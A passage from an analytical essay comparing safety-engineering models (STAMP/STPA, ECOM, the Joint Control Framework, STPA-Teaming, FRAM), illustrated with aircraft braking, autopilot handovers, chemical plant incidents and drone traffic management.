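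### Process models and the four conditions for control

A process model is a controller's picture of the state and behaviour of what it controls. A thermostat's model holds little more than the current temperature and the target. The manager of an oil refinery needs to know how well the staff maintain the safety equipment and whether they follow the rules. The head of the oil company has a less detailed picture of each refinery but needs to cover them all. An AI agent that edits code also acts on a picture of what the code does.

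Developers have process models too, including models of their own work. The United States lost a Milstar satellite because of a typing error in the data the launcher's control software used to steer. Each developer thought someone else was testing the software with the real data, but nobody was. Their wrong model of the testing process let the error through, which gave the software a wrong model of the flight.

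Control has four conditions: a process model, a goal, the ability to act and the ability to observe. In STAMP, the goal is a safety constraint, the ability to act depends on the downward channels, and the ability to observe depends on the upward ones.

An incident with Navy aircraft shows what happens when a controller has the wrong goal. As a planned test, a pilot moving missiles between bases aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile. The designers had programmed the weapons software to choose another missile if the selected one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software fired a live missile from a better position. The rule served the goal of a clear shot but did not prevent the software from replacing a dummy with a live missile.

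In 2012 a Tupolev airliner touched down softly in a crosswind in Moscow, and the switches that register weight on the wheels did not activate. The automation prevents pilots from reversing thrust in the air, so the thrust reversers, which redirect engine thrust to slow an aircraft after landing, would not deploy. The pilots expected them to work and set high engine power to stop sooner. The aircraft accelerated and hit a highway embankment. Because the automation's model wrongly represented the aircraft as still flying, the pilots lost a means of controlling it.

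Leveson's *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) uses STAMP to explain how errors of model and observation combined in the 2014 explosion at the Shell chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warmed it with liquid ethylbenzene. Everyone believed that ethylbenzene would not react with the catalyst pellets in the reactor. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had tested again. The reaction created hot spots, but the reactor had too few temperature sensors to detect them, and the displays did not show how fast the temperature was rising. The operators thought the reactor was warming too slowly and added heat.

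The plant's protection system made matters worse by closing the gas outlet when the liquid in a separation vessel rose too high. It did this to keep liquid out of the flare, the stack where the plant burns off waste gas. With the outlet closed, the pressure rose faster than the relief devices could release it. The designers had set up the automatic controls for normal running, so the controls did not stop the process when temperature and pressure became dangerous during the restart. None of the protective devices broke down before the explosion. Leveson also reports earlier incidents at other Shell sites after the change of catalyst, so the company had received feedback that could have corrected its model.

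### STPA on an aircraft's wheel brakes

Leveson and Thomas teach the four steps of STPA using the brakes of an airliner.

The analyst starts with losses, which can be anything the stakeholders find unacceptable, such as loss of life or injury (L-1) and loss of the vehicle or damage to it (L-2). The analyst then looks for hazards, which are system states that will lead to a loss under worst-case environmental conditions. Designers must be able to influence a hazard. For example, a nuclear plant's engineers cannot control the wind that might carry radioactive material to a city, but they can control whether the plant releases any. A hazard should not name a part such as the brakes, because that would narrow the search too early, or use the word "unsafe", because the analyst is supposed to specify what unsafe means.

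One of the hazards for the airliner is H-4, that the aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground. Leveson and Thomas divide it into smaller hazards, including these:

- H-4.1: the aircraft slows down too little on landing, after an abandoned takeoff or while taxiing.
- H-4.3: the aircraft slows down during takeoff after V1, the speed beyond which the crew is committed to taking off.

Turning a hazard round gives a constraint. For H-4.3, nothing may slow the aircraft after V1 during takeoff.

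Preventing one loss can mean accepting another. *Introduction to STPA* (Thomas, 2020) lists both a release of radioactive material and a plant shutdown as hazards of a nuclear power station. A shutdown is included because the loss of electricity is also a loss to the plant's owners. An operator may have to shut the plant down to prevent a release. Stakeholders can rank the losses in advance, and because every finding traces back to a loss, the ranking also applies to the findings.

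The analyst then draws the control structure, with the flight crew at the top, a computer called the Brake System Control Unit (BSCU) below it, and the wheel brakes at the bottom. The crew can arm the computer's automatic braking function (Autobrake), use the pedals, or switch the computer off. The computer sends brake commands.

The analyst uses each controller's responsibilities to work out what feedback it needs. The computer has to brake automatically after landing, so its process model must include whether the aircraft has landed. Switches that register weight on the wheels can provide that information. The crew has to switch the computer off if it malfunctions, so the crew needs a fault indication. If a responsibility has no feedback to support it, the analyst has found a gap in the design before the system is built.

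The third step is to ask how each control action could lead to a hazard. The table applies the four types of unsafe control action to Autobrake's brake command. "TBD" (to be determined) marks a value the engineers have yet to set.

| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard | Constraint on Autobrake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | Autobrake is armed but does not brake after landing | H-4.1 | Brake after every landing when armed |
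| Given | Autobrake brakes during a normal takeoff | H-4.3 | Never brake during a normal takeoff |
| Wrong time | Autobrake starts braking more than TBD seconds after touchdown | H-4.1 | Start within TBD seconds of touchdown |
| Wrong duration | Autobrake stops before the aircraft has slowed to TBD taxi speed | H-4.1 | Keep braking until the aircraft reaches that speed |

Here is the entry for a normal takeoff in the handbook's form:

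UCA-2: BSCU Autobrake provides Brake command during a normal takeoff [H-4.3]

It has five parts: the controller (BSCU Autobrake), the type (provides), the control action (Brake command), the context (during a normal takeoff) and the link to a hazard. Inverting it gives the constraint:

C-2: Autobrake must never command the brakes in a normal takeoff [UCA-2]

The context makes the action unsafe. The computer is meant to brake, and its braking is dangerous here only because the aircraft is taking off. The context has to describe the real situation, not the controller's understanding of it. "When it wrongly registers a landing" does not belong in the context because it describes a possible cause, and analysts identify causes in the fourth step. Analysts apply the same method to people. For example, it is an unsafe control action if the crew switches the computer off while it is working properly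 and the wheels are about to skid.

Leveson and Thomas call the four types "provably complete". This is plausible as long as "given" also covers a command that is too weak, too strong or in the wrong direction, which is how they classify braking that pulls the aircraft to one side. But a complete set of types does not guarantee a complete set of contexts, because someone still has to think of takeoff and every other situation in which braking would be dangerous. USENIX (2025), a computing association, has published slides from a Google engineer's talk that describe the output of STPA as a comprehensive list of the ways in which a system can have a loss. That is a fair description of the aim, but how complete the list is depends on the analysts' knowledge of the system.

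In the fourth step, the analyst looks for loss scenarios, the causes behind the unsafe control actions. Suppose Autobrake is armed and does not brake after landing. Leveson and Thomas work backwards from this to several explanations:

- The computer itself fails.
- The computer's process model has the aircraft already at rest. This can happen while the anti-skid function is working, because the wheel-speed signal may briefly drop to zero.
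- The model has the aircraft still in the air, because no signal of touchdown has arrived. The wheels may be sliding on a wet runway without turning, a crosswind may produce conflicting readings, a filter may delay the signal, or a sensor may have failed.

The analyst also has to consider correct commands that are not carried out. For example, the computer may send the brake command, but a wiring fault keeps it from reaching the brakes. For a security analysis, Leveson and Thomas add the question of how an attacker could produce the same effect, for instance by faking the wheel speed.

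Engineers can use each scenario to find a design change. For the false reading of zero speed, they could require the computer to compare the wheel speed with data from the inertial reference unit, which senses the aircraft's motion independently of the wheels. The crosswind scenario closely resembles the accident in Moscow, although there the missing signal blocked the thrust reversers rather than the brakes.

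Analysts keep an unsafe control action on the list even if the aircraft has a backup. The crew can brake with the pedals if Autobrake does nothing, but the backup may also fail or come too late. Analysts using STPA assume the worst case and assign no probabilities. Leveson argues that probabilities suit parts that wear out at random, whereas software and people don't fail in this way. The drawback is a long list of scenarios ranked only by the losses they lead to, so an engineer with 200 scenarios and money for ten changes has to judge by other means which ones are likely.

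### Evidence that the method works

Much of the evidence for STPA comes from people who developed or adopted it. Google began training its staff in the method in 2021 with a class of 40, and says it has found previously unknown problems and fixed them before they could cause outages. Site reliability engineering (SRE) is the work of keeping Google's services running. The USENIX article *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024) explains that the company wanted STPA because its engineers had spent 15 years trying to make systems behave as designed, and now also had to ask whether the design was right. STPA suits this question because an analyst can use it to find a missing constraint in a design even when every component follows that design perfectly.

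The method also changes how engineers look at outages. In Google's podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, Klein describes an outage as a loss of control. He contrasts the method with the "five whys", in which engineers go back along a timeline asking why each event happened until they reach a root cause. At a STAMP workshop, Thomas, Klein and Holthaus (2026, *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice*) had participants use a guide for on-call engineers to draw the control structure for handling a software outage, identifying the controller, the controlled process, the control actions and the feedback.

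Google's experience shows that a large software company finds STPA usable outside aviation. It does not show how many outages STPA prevented, or whether the same engineers would have found the problems as quickly with another method. Prevented outages are hard to count, so a better test would compare later outages in services analysed with STPA with those in similar services that engineers examined in their usual way.

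Leveson, who created STPA, makes the strongest recent case for it in her 2026 article. In 2018 she and Thomas had claimed that in all comparisons to date, STPA found every scenario that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. In 2026 she is more careful, and says that very few scientific comparisons with HAZOP exist. HAZOP (hazard and operability study) is the chemical industry's standard method, in which a team goes through a plant asking how flows, pressures and temperatures might deviate. According to Leveson, the published comparisons often set experienced HAZOP teams against STPA novices, and many use very simple systems. Using novices would make STPA look worse than it is. Using simple systems could favour either method, and it leaves open how STPA performs on the complex systems it was designed for.

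Her best example is a 2022 study by Jamal and colleagues of a fertiliser plant. A HAZOP team had examined the plant's carbon dioxide removal system before it went into operation and recommended 436 actions. The plant later had a hydrogen fire, partly because the team had missed a requirement for cutting off a gas supply valve when another unit shut down. A team of STPA experts then analysed the same system without knowing about the fire, using only information from before the plant started up. They found the causes of the fire and the corrective actions with fewer than half as many people as the HAZOP team and in less than half the time, although they knew the plant less well.

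This is good evidence that STPA can find problems that a competent HAZOP misses, particularly in automation and in what operators assume about it, but weaker evidence that STPA is better overall. The researchers chose a plant where events had already exposed a gap in the HAZOP, so the HAZOP was bound to do badly on that point. A fair comparison would also include plants where an accident had exposed something that an earlier STPA missed. Leveson asks for more comparisons, including of cost, and writes that the process industry needs better tools "even if the answer is not STAMP".

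### Loops without numbers

Bar Or and colleagues object that the loops in STAMP are logical and contain no numbers. The control structure is the same for a driver who checks the speedometer every four seconds and one who checks it every forty, although only the first can hold a steady speed on a hilly road. An engineer designing a cruise control needs to know how quickly the car responds and how strongly the controller should react, and the control structure doesn't include this information.

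Leveson and Thomas say that a control structure is not an executable model or a simulation, because it often includes parts, such as people, for which no such model exists. Designers can also use a control structure before they have chosen the parts that would supply the numbers for a simulation.

They can also reply that STPA shows where numbers have to go. The entry for late braking contains a blank, "TBD seconds", which the engineers must fill before the constraint means anything. They can do this with ordinary mechanics. If an aircraft touches down at speed *v* with a length *L* of runway left, and the brakes slow it at a constant rate *a*, the longest delay before braking that still lets it stop in time is

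t = (L − v²/2a) / v

Suppose the aircraft lands at 70 metres a second with 1,800 metres of runway left. With braking of 2 metres per second squared, it needs 1,225 metres to stop, which leaves 575 metres, or about 8 seconds, before braking must start. On a wet runway that allows only 1.5 metres per second squared, it needs 1,633 metres, and braking must start within 2.4 seconds. STPA led the engineers to look for this limit, but the control structure would not have shown them that it depends on the runway.

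The reply is weaker for faults that come from the dynamics of the loop, such as overshoot caused by delay, in which every command may follow sensibly from the last reading. Leveson and Thomas say in a footnote that the settings of a standard industrial controller represent beliefs about how the process behaves, so a badly tuned controller has a false process model. This gives the fault a place in the classification, but an analyst can't find it by reading the diagram. Someone has to simulate or test the loop. Leveson's book includes an appendix on system dynamics, a technique for simulating feedback and delay over time, so she does not expect the diagram to replace simulation.

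For brakes and engines, the objection is a reason to use STPA alongside numerical analysis, as aircraft engineers already do. The objection matters more at the upper levels of the control structure. Nobody has reliable equations for how quickly a regulator notices a change in an industry or how strongly a company reacts to a fine, so an analyst may only be able to write "too late" about a standard that takes years to appear.

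## What a layer is: goals and time scales against lines of authority

Adaptive cruise control appears next to the car in both ECOM and STAMP diagrams, but for different reasons. In ECOM it belongs to the tracking layer because it holds a speed and a gap. In a STAMP control structure it comes directly below the driver because the driver can set it, override it and switch it off.

An ECOM layer is a kind of activity, defined by the goal it serves and how long it takes. One driver may work on all four layers within a minute, and a driver and a machine may work on the same one. STAMP levels are positions in a chain of authority, so an analyst places a controller by asking whose commands it must follow and which controllers must follow its own. Each box in a STAMP diagram is a distinct controller, though that controller may be a group, such as the flight crew in the brake analysis.

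ECOM sorts activities into classes, while STAMP ranks controllers by who has authority over whom. ECOM's classes can therefore be applied to a single person, but STAMP's ranking needs at least two controllers. It can also leave two controllers unranked when neither has authority over the other, such as two drivers on the same road.

Short definitions of STPA do not always make clear that its layers are lines of authority. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) quotes the STPA handbook's description of a hierarchical control structure as "a system model that is composed of feedback control loops". Apart from the word "hierarchical", that would also describe ECOM. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) more precisely describes STPA's model as a hierarchy of controllers that impose constraints on controlled processes.

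The scheme that Woltjer and colleagues used to code the Boeing 747 crews shows that layers don't correspond one-to-one with levels of authority. It places air traffic control's clearances on two layers. A clearance to land or to follow a standard route is on the monitoring layer, while a clearance to turn or climb immediately is on the regulating layer. The table arranges some of the scheme's activities by layer, with the controllers in STAMP's order of authority from left to right.

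| ECOM layer | Air traffic control | Flight crew | Autopilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting | | Considers another runway or airport | |
| Monitoring | Clears the flight to land | Replans the flight path, decides which functions to give the autopilot | |
| Regulating | Clears an immediate turn | Sets the autopilot's heading, carries out procedures | |
| Tracking | | Moves the thrust levers | Moves the flight controls |

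Layers and levels often match, because people with authority tend to set goals for longer periods. They differ when a superior gives an urgent order, or when someone with no subordinates plans a year ahead.

No published paper seems to compare ECOM with STAMP directly, although Hollnagel, Woods and Leveson edited *Resilience Engineering* together in 2006. Woltjer and colleagues cite that book and list more than 30 applications of COCOM and ECOM, but do not discuss STAMP. The four cases below therefore test the definitions by reasoning. A trial in which analysts used both models on the same work might reveal other differences.

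### One pilot who flies and plans at once

Suppose a pilot alone in a light aircraft is flying by hand through cloud towards an airfield where the weather is getting worse. While holding height and heading, the pilot works out whether there is enough fuel to reach another airfield 80 kilometres away.

In ECOM, keeping the wings level is tracking, holding the chosen height is regulating, following the fuel and weather is monitoring, and deciding whether to give up the first airfield is targeting. The diagram shows that one person does all of this at once and that the layers can interfere with each other. An aircraft sinking unnoticed at 500 feet a minute loses about 170 feet while the pilot studies a chart for 20 seconds. ECOM does not represent the height below which this becomes dangerous, so the analyst has to add it.

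A STAMP control structure has one box for the pilot, above the aircraft. All four activities happen inside that box, and the fuel and weather are part of the pilot's process model. An STPA analyst can still write both relevant unsafe control actions and trace each to a hazard: the pilot does not turn towards the other airfield before the fuel falls below a set amount, and the pilot does not correct a descent below the safe height. The diagram does not connect them, although time spent with the chart helps to prevent the first and may cause the second. To find the connection, the analyst has to ask what else the pilot was doing.

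If the pilot were drawn as two boxes, a planner above a flyer, the arrow between them would represent authority, which nobody has over themselves in the sense that an air traffic controller has it over a pilot. The diagram would also treat the boxes as independent, although they would share one pair of eyes. The idea isn't absurd, since people do fail to carry out their own plans, and crew 5 in the 747 experiment discussed its engines at length without acting.

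### A pilot and an autopilot sharing one activity

Suppose an airliner's autopilot holds the height while the pilot slows the aircraft with the thrust levers. Height and speed each depend on both controllers. If the pilot reduces thrust too far, the autopilot raises the nose to stay at the same height, which slows the aircraft further and can bring it close to a stall.

ECOM is useful here because it treats the pilot's hand movements and the autopilot's movements as parts of the same tracking, which makes it natural to study how they are coupled. But the loops would look the same if the autopilot also controlled the thrust, and they do not show which one gives way when the pilot and autopilot conflict. The analyst has to add who does what and who can overrule whom.

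In STAMP the pilot is above the autopilot, with one arrow to the autopilot and another straight to the engines. The diagram shows that the pilot may disconnect the autopilot. Ordinary STPA can also express the danger, in an entry such as "Pilot reduces thrust while the autopilot is holding height near minimum speed", where the autopilot's behaviour is the context of the pilot's action. But the analyst has to think of that context, and the method does not specifically prompt them to go through the combinations of what the pilot and autopilot might be doing.

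### Two peers with no superior

Two light aircraft approach the same runway at an airfield without a control tower. The pilots watch for each other and announce their positions by radio.

An analyst using ECOM can draw this in two ways. The pilots and their aircraft can form one joint cognitive system whose goal is an orderly pair of landings. The radio calls are then part of monitoring, and one pilot's decision to slow down is part of regulating. Alternatively, each pilot and aircraft can form a separate joint system, with the other system as a disturbance. The first drawing assumes that the pilots share a goal and agree on how to reach it. If each believes that the other will give way, it leaves out the conflicting expectations that are about to cause a collision.

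A STAMP analyst draws the two pilots as boxes side by side, each above its own aircraft, and neither has authority over the other. The constraint that the aircraft must stay apart applies to the pair, so neither pilot can enforce it alone. The analyst would then find an aviation authority above them whose right-of-way rules determine who lands first. These rules are feedforward control, written long before the flight. Peers usually have a superior like this who is not present, and the diagram is good at showing whether anyone has written a rule for the case.

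A safety control structure shows radio calls between pilots less well. The third step of STPA examines control actions, so it does not cover a call such as "on final approach", which is not a command. If both pilots transmit at once and neither hears the other, the analyst will find the problem only in the fourth step, as a reason why one of them was wrong about the traffic.

### Control that passes from the autopilot to the crew

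In the 747 experiment, the autopilot's heading failure was meant to make the crews take over. Three of the 12 crews had already switched the autopilot off and so did not meet the problem in the same way. The others noticed it fairly quickly, so Woltjer and colleagues examined only three crews' handling of the autopilot in detail. Crews 10 and 12 disconnected it when they saw it was not working, and did not consider using it again. Crew 6, which had been flying by hand, switched it on for the second approach to reduce workload, and then checked how it was performing.

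ECOM's coding scheme treats the choice of whether the crew or the autopilot will perform a function as an activity on the monitoring or regulating layer. Crew 6's choice belonged to monitoring, while engaging and checking the autopilot belonged to regulating. Tracking continues throughout, but the autopilot takes it over from the crew.

The STAMP diagram has arrows from the crew to the autopilot and to the flight controls, and both are there before, during and after the handover. STPA describes the timing in words, for example "Crew takes over more than TBD seconds after the autopilot stops turning". Neither the STAMP diagram nor the nested-loop diagram has a time axis, so neither shows who was in control at a given moment. Woltjer and colleagues had to make their own timelines.

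### The Joint Control Framework

The main product of Lundberg and Johansson's Joint Control Framework is a chart called a score, as in music, with time running from left to right. The analyst marks each perception, decision and action at the time it happened. The height of the mark shows its level on a six-level scale called "levels of autonomy in cognitive control". No level on this scale has authority over another, and one person can work at all six, so they resemble ECOM's layers much more than STAMP's levels.

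*Human Autonomy in Future Drone Traffic* (Lundberg, Arvola and Palmerius, 2021) applies the framework to managing drones over cities. The table gives the paper's six ranks, with examples mostly from the same study.

| Rank | What the controller settles | Example with drones |
|---|---|---|
| 6. Frames | What kind of situation this is | Drones as entertainment or as a delivery service |
| 5. Effects | Which qualities matter | Safety, accessibility |
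| 4. Values | How much of each quality, and the trade-offs | The lowest acceptable score on a measure of safety |
| 3. Generic | Which reusable plan or pattern to use | Giving each service its own flight height |
| 2. Implementation | Which resources will carry out the plan | A drone model with a certain turning radius and noise |
| 1. Physical | What to do to which object | Steering round a hazard |

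The Joint Control Framework's ranks run from why, through what, to how. ECOM's layers do too, but each also has a typical duration. The framework plots duration on the horizontal axis, so a decision at the top of the scale can take a second. This suits emergencies, where a pilot can change the frame (rank 6) by suddenly seeing a slow response as a fault, in less time than it takes to turn the aircraft.

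Here is how an analyst might record the 747's heading failure. The times are invented.

| Seconds | Who or what | Event | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Autopilot | Does not begin the turn | 1 |
| 12 | First officer | Perception: the heading has not changed | 1 |
| 14 | Captain | Decision: this is a fault, not a slow response | 6 |
| 16 | Captain | Decision: fly the turn by hand | 2 |
| 18 | Captain | Action: disconnects the autopilot and turns | 1 |
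| 40 | First officer | Perception: the flight is back on its planned path | 3 |

Nothing was turning the aircraft for 18 seconds, and nobody knew this for the first 12. Neither an ECOM nor a STAMP diagram shows these durations, but the score does. However, the score records who acted, not who had the authority to act. If the first officer had disconnected the autopilot against the captain's orders, only the name beside the action would be different.

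The drone study shows why this matters once machines do most of the work. In ordinary air traffic control, one person manages about 7 to 15 aircraft in a sector. Drones over a city would cross the screen much faster and could produce many conflicts in a short time, so Lundberg and colleagues expect an autonomous system to manage their movements while a human manager handles restricted areas, unforeseen events and the total load. In their simulator, the manager can add a no-fly area or change the permitted flight heights, and the delivery services must then renegotiate their flight plans with the control authority.

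Lundberg and colleagues argue that autonomy low on the scale can prevent autonomy higher up, and vice versa. For example, if every drone is free to pick its own path, the manager cannot promise a neighbourhood a quiet evening, and if the manager fences off the neighbourhood, the drones have fewer paths to choose from. The fence is a constraint that one controller imposes on others, as in STAMP. Lundberg and colleagues ask how people can constrain, direct and coordinate autonomous systems, but their framework has no separate notation for the authority to do so.

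The evidence for the framework in this study is modest. Four people, most of them from air traffic control, took part in a first workshop, and five experienced people from the same field discussed the chosen scenario in a second. The researchers then analysed simulated traffic. This shows that analysts can describe an episode in these terms and use the description in design, but not that two analysts would produce the same score or that systems designed this way work better.

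*Autonomy Degradation Workspace* applies the framework to handovers in air traffic management. The paper describes four steps: someone or something identifies that the human is needed, the automation works out whether, when and how to present information, the human perceives it and responds, and the automation carries out the solution. The timing adapts to the situation, while the amount of detail stays fixed so that the human knows what to expect. This is meant to avoid sudden handovers and spare people from watching the automation just in case. Because the automation still acts in the last step, the human takes over choosing a solution but not tracking, so the two have control on different layers.

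### STPA for teams

Leveson's group came to the same problems starting from STAMP, the model Leveson created. In *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory*, Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi (2023) acknowledge that STAMP does not fully define the more complex interactions between controllers that work together. They note that in most current automation, a human sets the goal, supervises and intervenes, while the machine controls the aircraft by feedback. People in teams also swap roles, help each other and change who is in charge, and designers want machines that can take part in this.

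Kopeikin and colleagues define nine ways in which controllers collaborate. Four of them bear directly on the test cases:

- Lateral coordination: controllers coordinate directly, without one commanding the other.
- Shared authority: more than one controller has authority over the same process.
- Transfer of authority: one controller passes authority to another.
- Dynamic hierarchy: the order of who commands whom changes during operation.

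The other five are keeping the controllers' process models aligned, closing control loops for one another, and changes in the group's authority, in its membership and in its connections.

They also classify the structure in which this happens. Controllers may be supervisor and subordinate, peers, or a mixture. They may exchange messages, only observe one another, or have to predict what the others will do. They may have been designed to work together, or they may meet for the first time in the field. The two pilots at the airfield without a tower are peers who exchange messages, or who can only observe each other if their radios fail.

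One of their examples is ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision. The diagram shows air traffic controllers above two flight crews, each with an ACAS X unit in its aircraft, and has arrows for lateral coordination as well as for control and feedback. The units have to coordinate so that they recommend compatible manoeuvres. If both crews climb, the aircraft may stay on course to collide.

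Kopeikin and colleagues used this scheme to sort 101 interactions from the aerospace literature. In their sample, systems not yet in service had more complex interactions than those already in use. They warn that the sample does not represent all systems, and planned systems are likely to be more ambitious than finished ones. The difference still supports their view that designers are moving towards arrangements that the older method does not cover well.

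The larger change is to the third step of STPA. The analyst no longer examines one controller's action at a time and looks for unsafe combinations instead. For the 747's turn, with two controllers and one action, there are four combinations:

| Autopilot turns the aircraft | Crew turns the aircraft | Unsafe when |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | The aircraft must turn to avoid other traffic |
| Yes | No | The autopilot has the wrong heading |
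| No | Yes | The crew has misheard the heading |
| Yes | Yes | They are steering towards different headings |

The top row is a gap and the bottom row is an overlap. Kopeikin and colleagues use two controllers and two actions, which gives 16 rows. Each controller may or may not perform each action, so the number of combinations is 2 to the power of (controllers × actions). Three controllers with four actions give 2¹² = 4,096 combinations. Kopeikin and colleagues therefore developed an algorithm to keep the list manageable and automate part of the work.

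For timing, STPA for teams adds eight orderings of the starts and ends of actions. The heading failure fits the ordering in which one controller ends an action before the other starts it, and the 18 seconds in the invented score are the interval between the two. An analyst using STPA for teams therefore has a reason to ask about this interval before the system exists, and can then get its length from a score made in a simulator.

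Even ordinary STPA finds some timing faults. Kopeikin and colleagues give the example of an operator who approves plans that an automated fleet controller proposes for a group of drones. One unsafe control action is that the operator approves a plan too late, when it no longer suits the mission. A possible cause is that the fleet controller revises the plan so often that the operator never finishes reviewing it. If a new plan arrives every 20 seconds and a review takes 30 seconds, every approval is out of date. The two controllers are on different levels, and the fault arises because they work on different time scales. The analysts found it by following the chain of authority, whereas someone using ECOM would have found it by comparing durations.

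*System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, Kopeikin's 2024 MIT doctoral thesis, develops this into a full method called STPA-Teaming. The analyst examines gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches in authority, then looks for their causes among the nine kinds of collaboration. Kopeikin applied the method to a team of crewed and uncrewed aircraft and found causes that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. This is encouraging but not a strong test, because a second analysis with more questions will usually find more, particularly when its author designed the questions. The result also does not show how many of the new causes would have mattered. Leveson supervised the thesis, so a comparison by an independent group would be stronger evidence.

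### How far the extensions close the gap

Both schools now have tools for the second and fourth cases, in which a person and a machine share an activity or hand it over. The Joint Control Framework added time to the cognitive systems tradition, and STPA-Teaming added sideways links and the order of actions to STAMP. STPA-Teaming is the better tool for the peers at the airfield, because it includes the radio call in the control structure and covers the case where neither pilot gives way. A Joint Control Framework score could show that each pilot expected the other to yield, but not which of them had right of way.

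The difference remains for a lone pilot. STPA-Teaming analyses combinations of controllers, and here there is only one. Its general diagram shows that each controller has limited capacity, which is the closest it comes to describing a pilot who loses height while reading a chart. But it treats capacity as a property of the whole controller and does not divide the pilot's work into activities that compete for it. An analyst who wants to know which activity will suffer first needs something like ECOM's layers.

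The extensions also leave the order of work unchanged. An STPA-Teaming analyst starts from losses and hazards and keeps only the combinations that lead to them. An analyst using a score starts from what people and machines did, including much that was harmless. The two schools now describe many of the same events, but STAMP still sorts them by who may command whom, while the nested-loop models sort them by what the activity is for.

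An analyst can carry some of the layering in operator control loops into a safety control structure by listing separate control actions for separate layers. In the air traffic handover, "choose a solution" and "carry out the solution" would be two actions, and authority over one would pass to the human while the machine kept authority over the other. STPA-Teaming can represent this without modification, but it has no step for making the split, so whether the layers appear depends on how finely the analyst divides the actions.

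## Being in control against keeping within constraints

Hollnagel and Woods consider a joint cognitive system in control when it can reach its goals and recover from surprises, while Leveson considers a system safe when its safety constraints hold. Goals also matter in STAMP, because a controller tries to achieve them while satisfying the constraints. Leveson's *A True Sociotechnical Approach to Safety in Complex Systems* describes these constraints as limits on how a system can achieve its goals. An STPA analysis can cover goals too, since a missed quota can count as a loss.

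The two models differ on what an analyst should look for. A constraint rules out certain states, and an analyst can check whether the system is in one of them. Being in control is an ability that shows mainly when something unexpected happens. A system can therefore keep within its constraints without being in control, or the reverse.

### Safe but not in control

*Safety III* (Leveson, 2020) mentions accidents and incidents in which the autopilot compensated for a failing aircraft engine. The pilots learned of the problem only when the autopilot stopped compensating, which left them too little time to diagnose it and react.

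In an example with invented figures, the right engine of a twin-engined airliner slowly loses thrust, which pulls the aircraft to the right. The autopilot corrects this by turning the control wheel to the left, one degree further each minute, up to a limit of 20 degrees. After 15 minutes the wheel is at 15 degrees, and the aircraft is still on course at the right height and speed. Then the ice choking the engine melts and the engine recovers. The aircraft has kept its distance from the ground and from other traffic throughout. If the ice had lasted a little over five more minutes, the autopilot would have reached its limit, and the aircraft would have started to roll without the crew knowing why.

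In ECOM's terms, tracking worked but monitoring failed, because nobody was following the state of the engines. In Hollnagel, Nåbo and Lau's paper on driving, being in control requires control on all layers at the same time, so this joint system was not in control, even though the flight ended well.

An STPA analyst reaches the same conclusion only after adding a constraint, for example that the crew must learn of a failing engine while they still have time to respond. *Safety-III* (Leveson, 2026) supports such a constraint in general terms with three design conditions taken from Rasmussen. People must be able to detect a hazardous state or its precursor, get accurate information about the system in time to use it, and take some action that can correct the problem. The airliner's design did not meet the first two. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, the tsunami flooded electrical equipment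 in the basement, and the highly trained operators lost both their instruments and their means of acting.

Leveson defines resilience as a system's ability to maintain its safety constraints when something unplanned happens. This turns the ability to cope into requirements that engineers can write down and check. The drawback is that someone has to anticipate the engine failure, or at least consider the engines, beforehand. She concedes that designing for unforeseen events may not always be possible and that resilience will always have limits.

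### In control but not safe

A chemical plant can meet its daily quota while polluting its surroundings. Leveson uses this example to show that more things can go right while more things go wrong.

Suppose a plant has a quota of 200 tonnes a day and may release at most 5 kilograms of solvent into the river. At noon a pump fails. The shift supervisor compares two ways of making up the loss, moves production to an older line, postpones a cleaning job, calls in two more operators and warns the next shift that the older line runs hot. The plant makes its 200 tonnes, but the older line has no solvent trap, so 30 kilograms of solvent go into the river.

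By COCOM's criteria, the supervisor was in the strategic mode, because they had several goals and enough time, and based their actions on predictions. The plant reached its goal and recovered from a surprise, but it also released six times the permitted amount of solvent.

Hollnagel could reply that pollution is an unwanted outcome, so the plant was not in control. That works if the analyst counts a clean river among the plant's goals, but neither COCOM nor ECOM includes a step for consulting the plant's neighbours. In STPA, the stakeholders who name the losses can include people who have no part in running the plant. STPA is better here because good control only helps a system reach the goals it already has.

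### Process model and construct

The crew with the failing engine believed that both engines were healthy. In STAMP this is an error in their process model, which an analyst can find by comparing their beliefs with the state of the engines. Leveson notes that a computer's process model may be stored in variables that an engineer can read. An analyst has to ask people what they believed or infer it.

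Hollnagel calls the controller's understanding in COCOM's cycle the construct. It guides action, as a process model does, but like Neisser's schemas it also directs what the controller looks for. A crew flying to Amsterdam in a storm may have an accurate report of the weather there but fail to ask about Brussels, an error that involves no false belief.

An STPA analyst could correctly record this as missing feedback about Brussels, but that might lead to the wrong remedy. If the crew could have got the Brussels weather by asking, an extra display will help only if they look at it, and the analyst still has to find out why they did not ask.

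The construct is harder to check than the process model, because a failure to ask a question cannot be compared with the facts as a false belief can. Analysts have to infer people's expectations from what they say, look at and do, and may reach different conclusions. The process model is therefore better for reviewing a design, while the construct is better for explaining why people did not use good information.

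Work on STAMP has moved some way towards the construct. Leveson writes that systems-theoretic tools can identify what in a person's surroundings leads to a wrong mental model or makes the error hard to notice. Montes (2016), in *Using STPA to Inform Developmental Product Testing*, a doctoral thesis that Leveson supervised, argued that STPA needed more guidance on how people contribute to accidents. Montes refined the process model and placed it in a sequence of questions. The analyst asks whether information is available, whether the controller detects it, how it affects the process model, how the controller decides, and how the controller carries out the action. Montes also added human engineering considerations and organisational influences such as policy.

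An analyst can use this sequence to distinguish a weather report that nobody offered from one that nobody noticed. But the sequence resembles the information-processing view that Hollnagel and Woods criticised in 1983. An analyst who wants to know how the crew's expectations shaped its search has to ask about that separately.

### FRAM and ordinary variation

Hollnagel's later method, FRAM, has neither ranks of authority nor nested loops. The analyst describes work as a set of functions, which are activities that people, machines or organisations perform. Each function is drawn as a hexagon whose six corners represent the ways it can connect to other functions. The definitions in the table follow *Teaming with industrial cobots* (Adriaensen, Costantino and colleagues, 2021). The example is a nurse giving a patient a drug that needs 30 minutes to work and must take effect before surgery.

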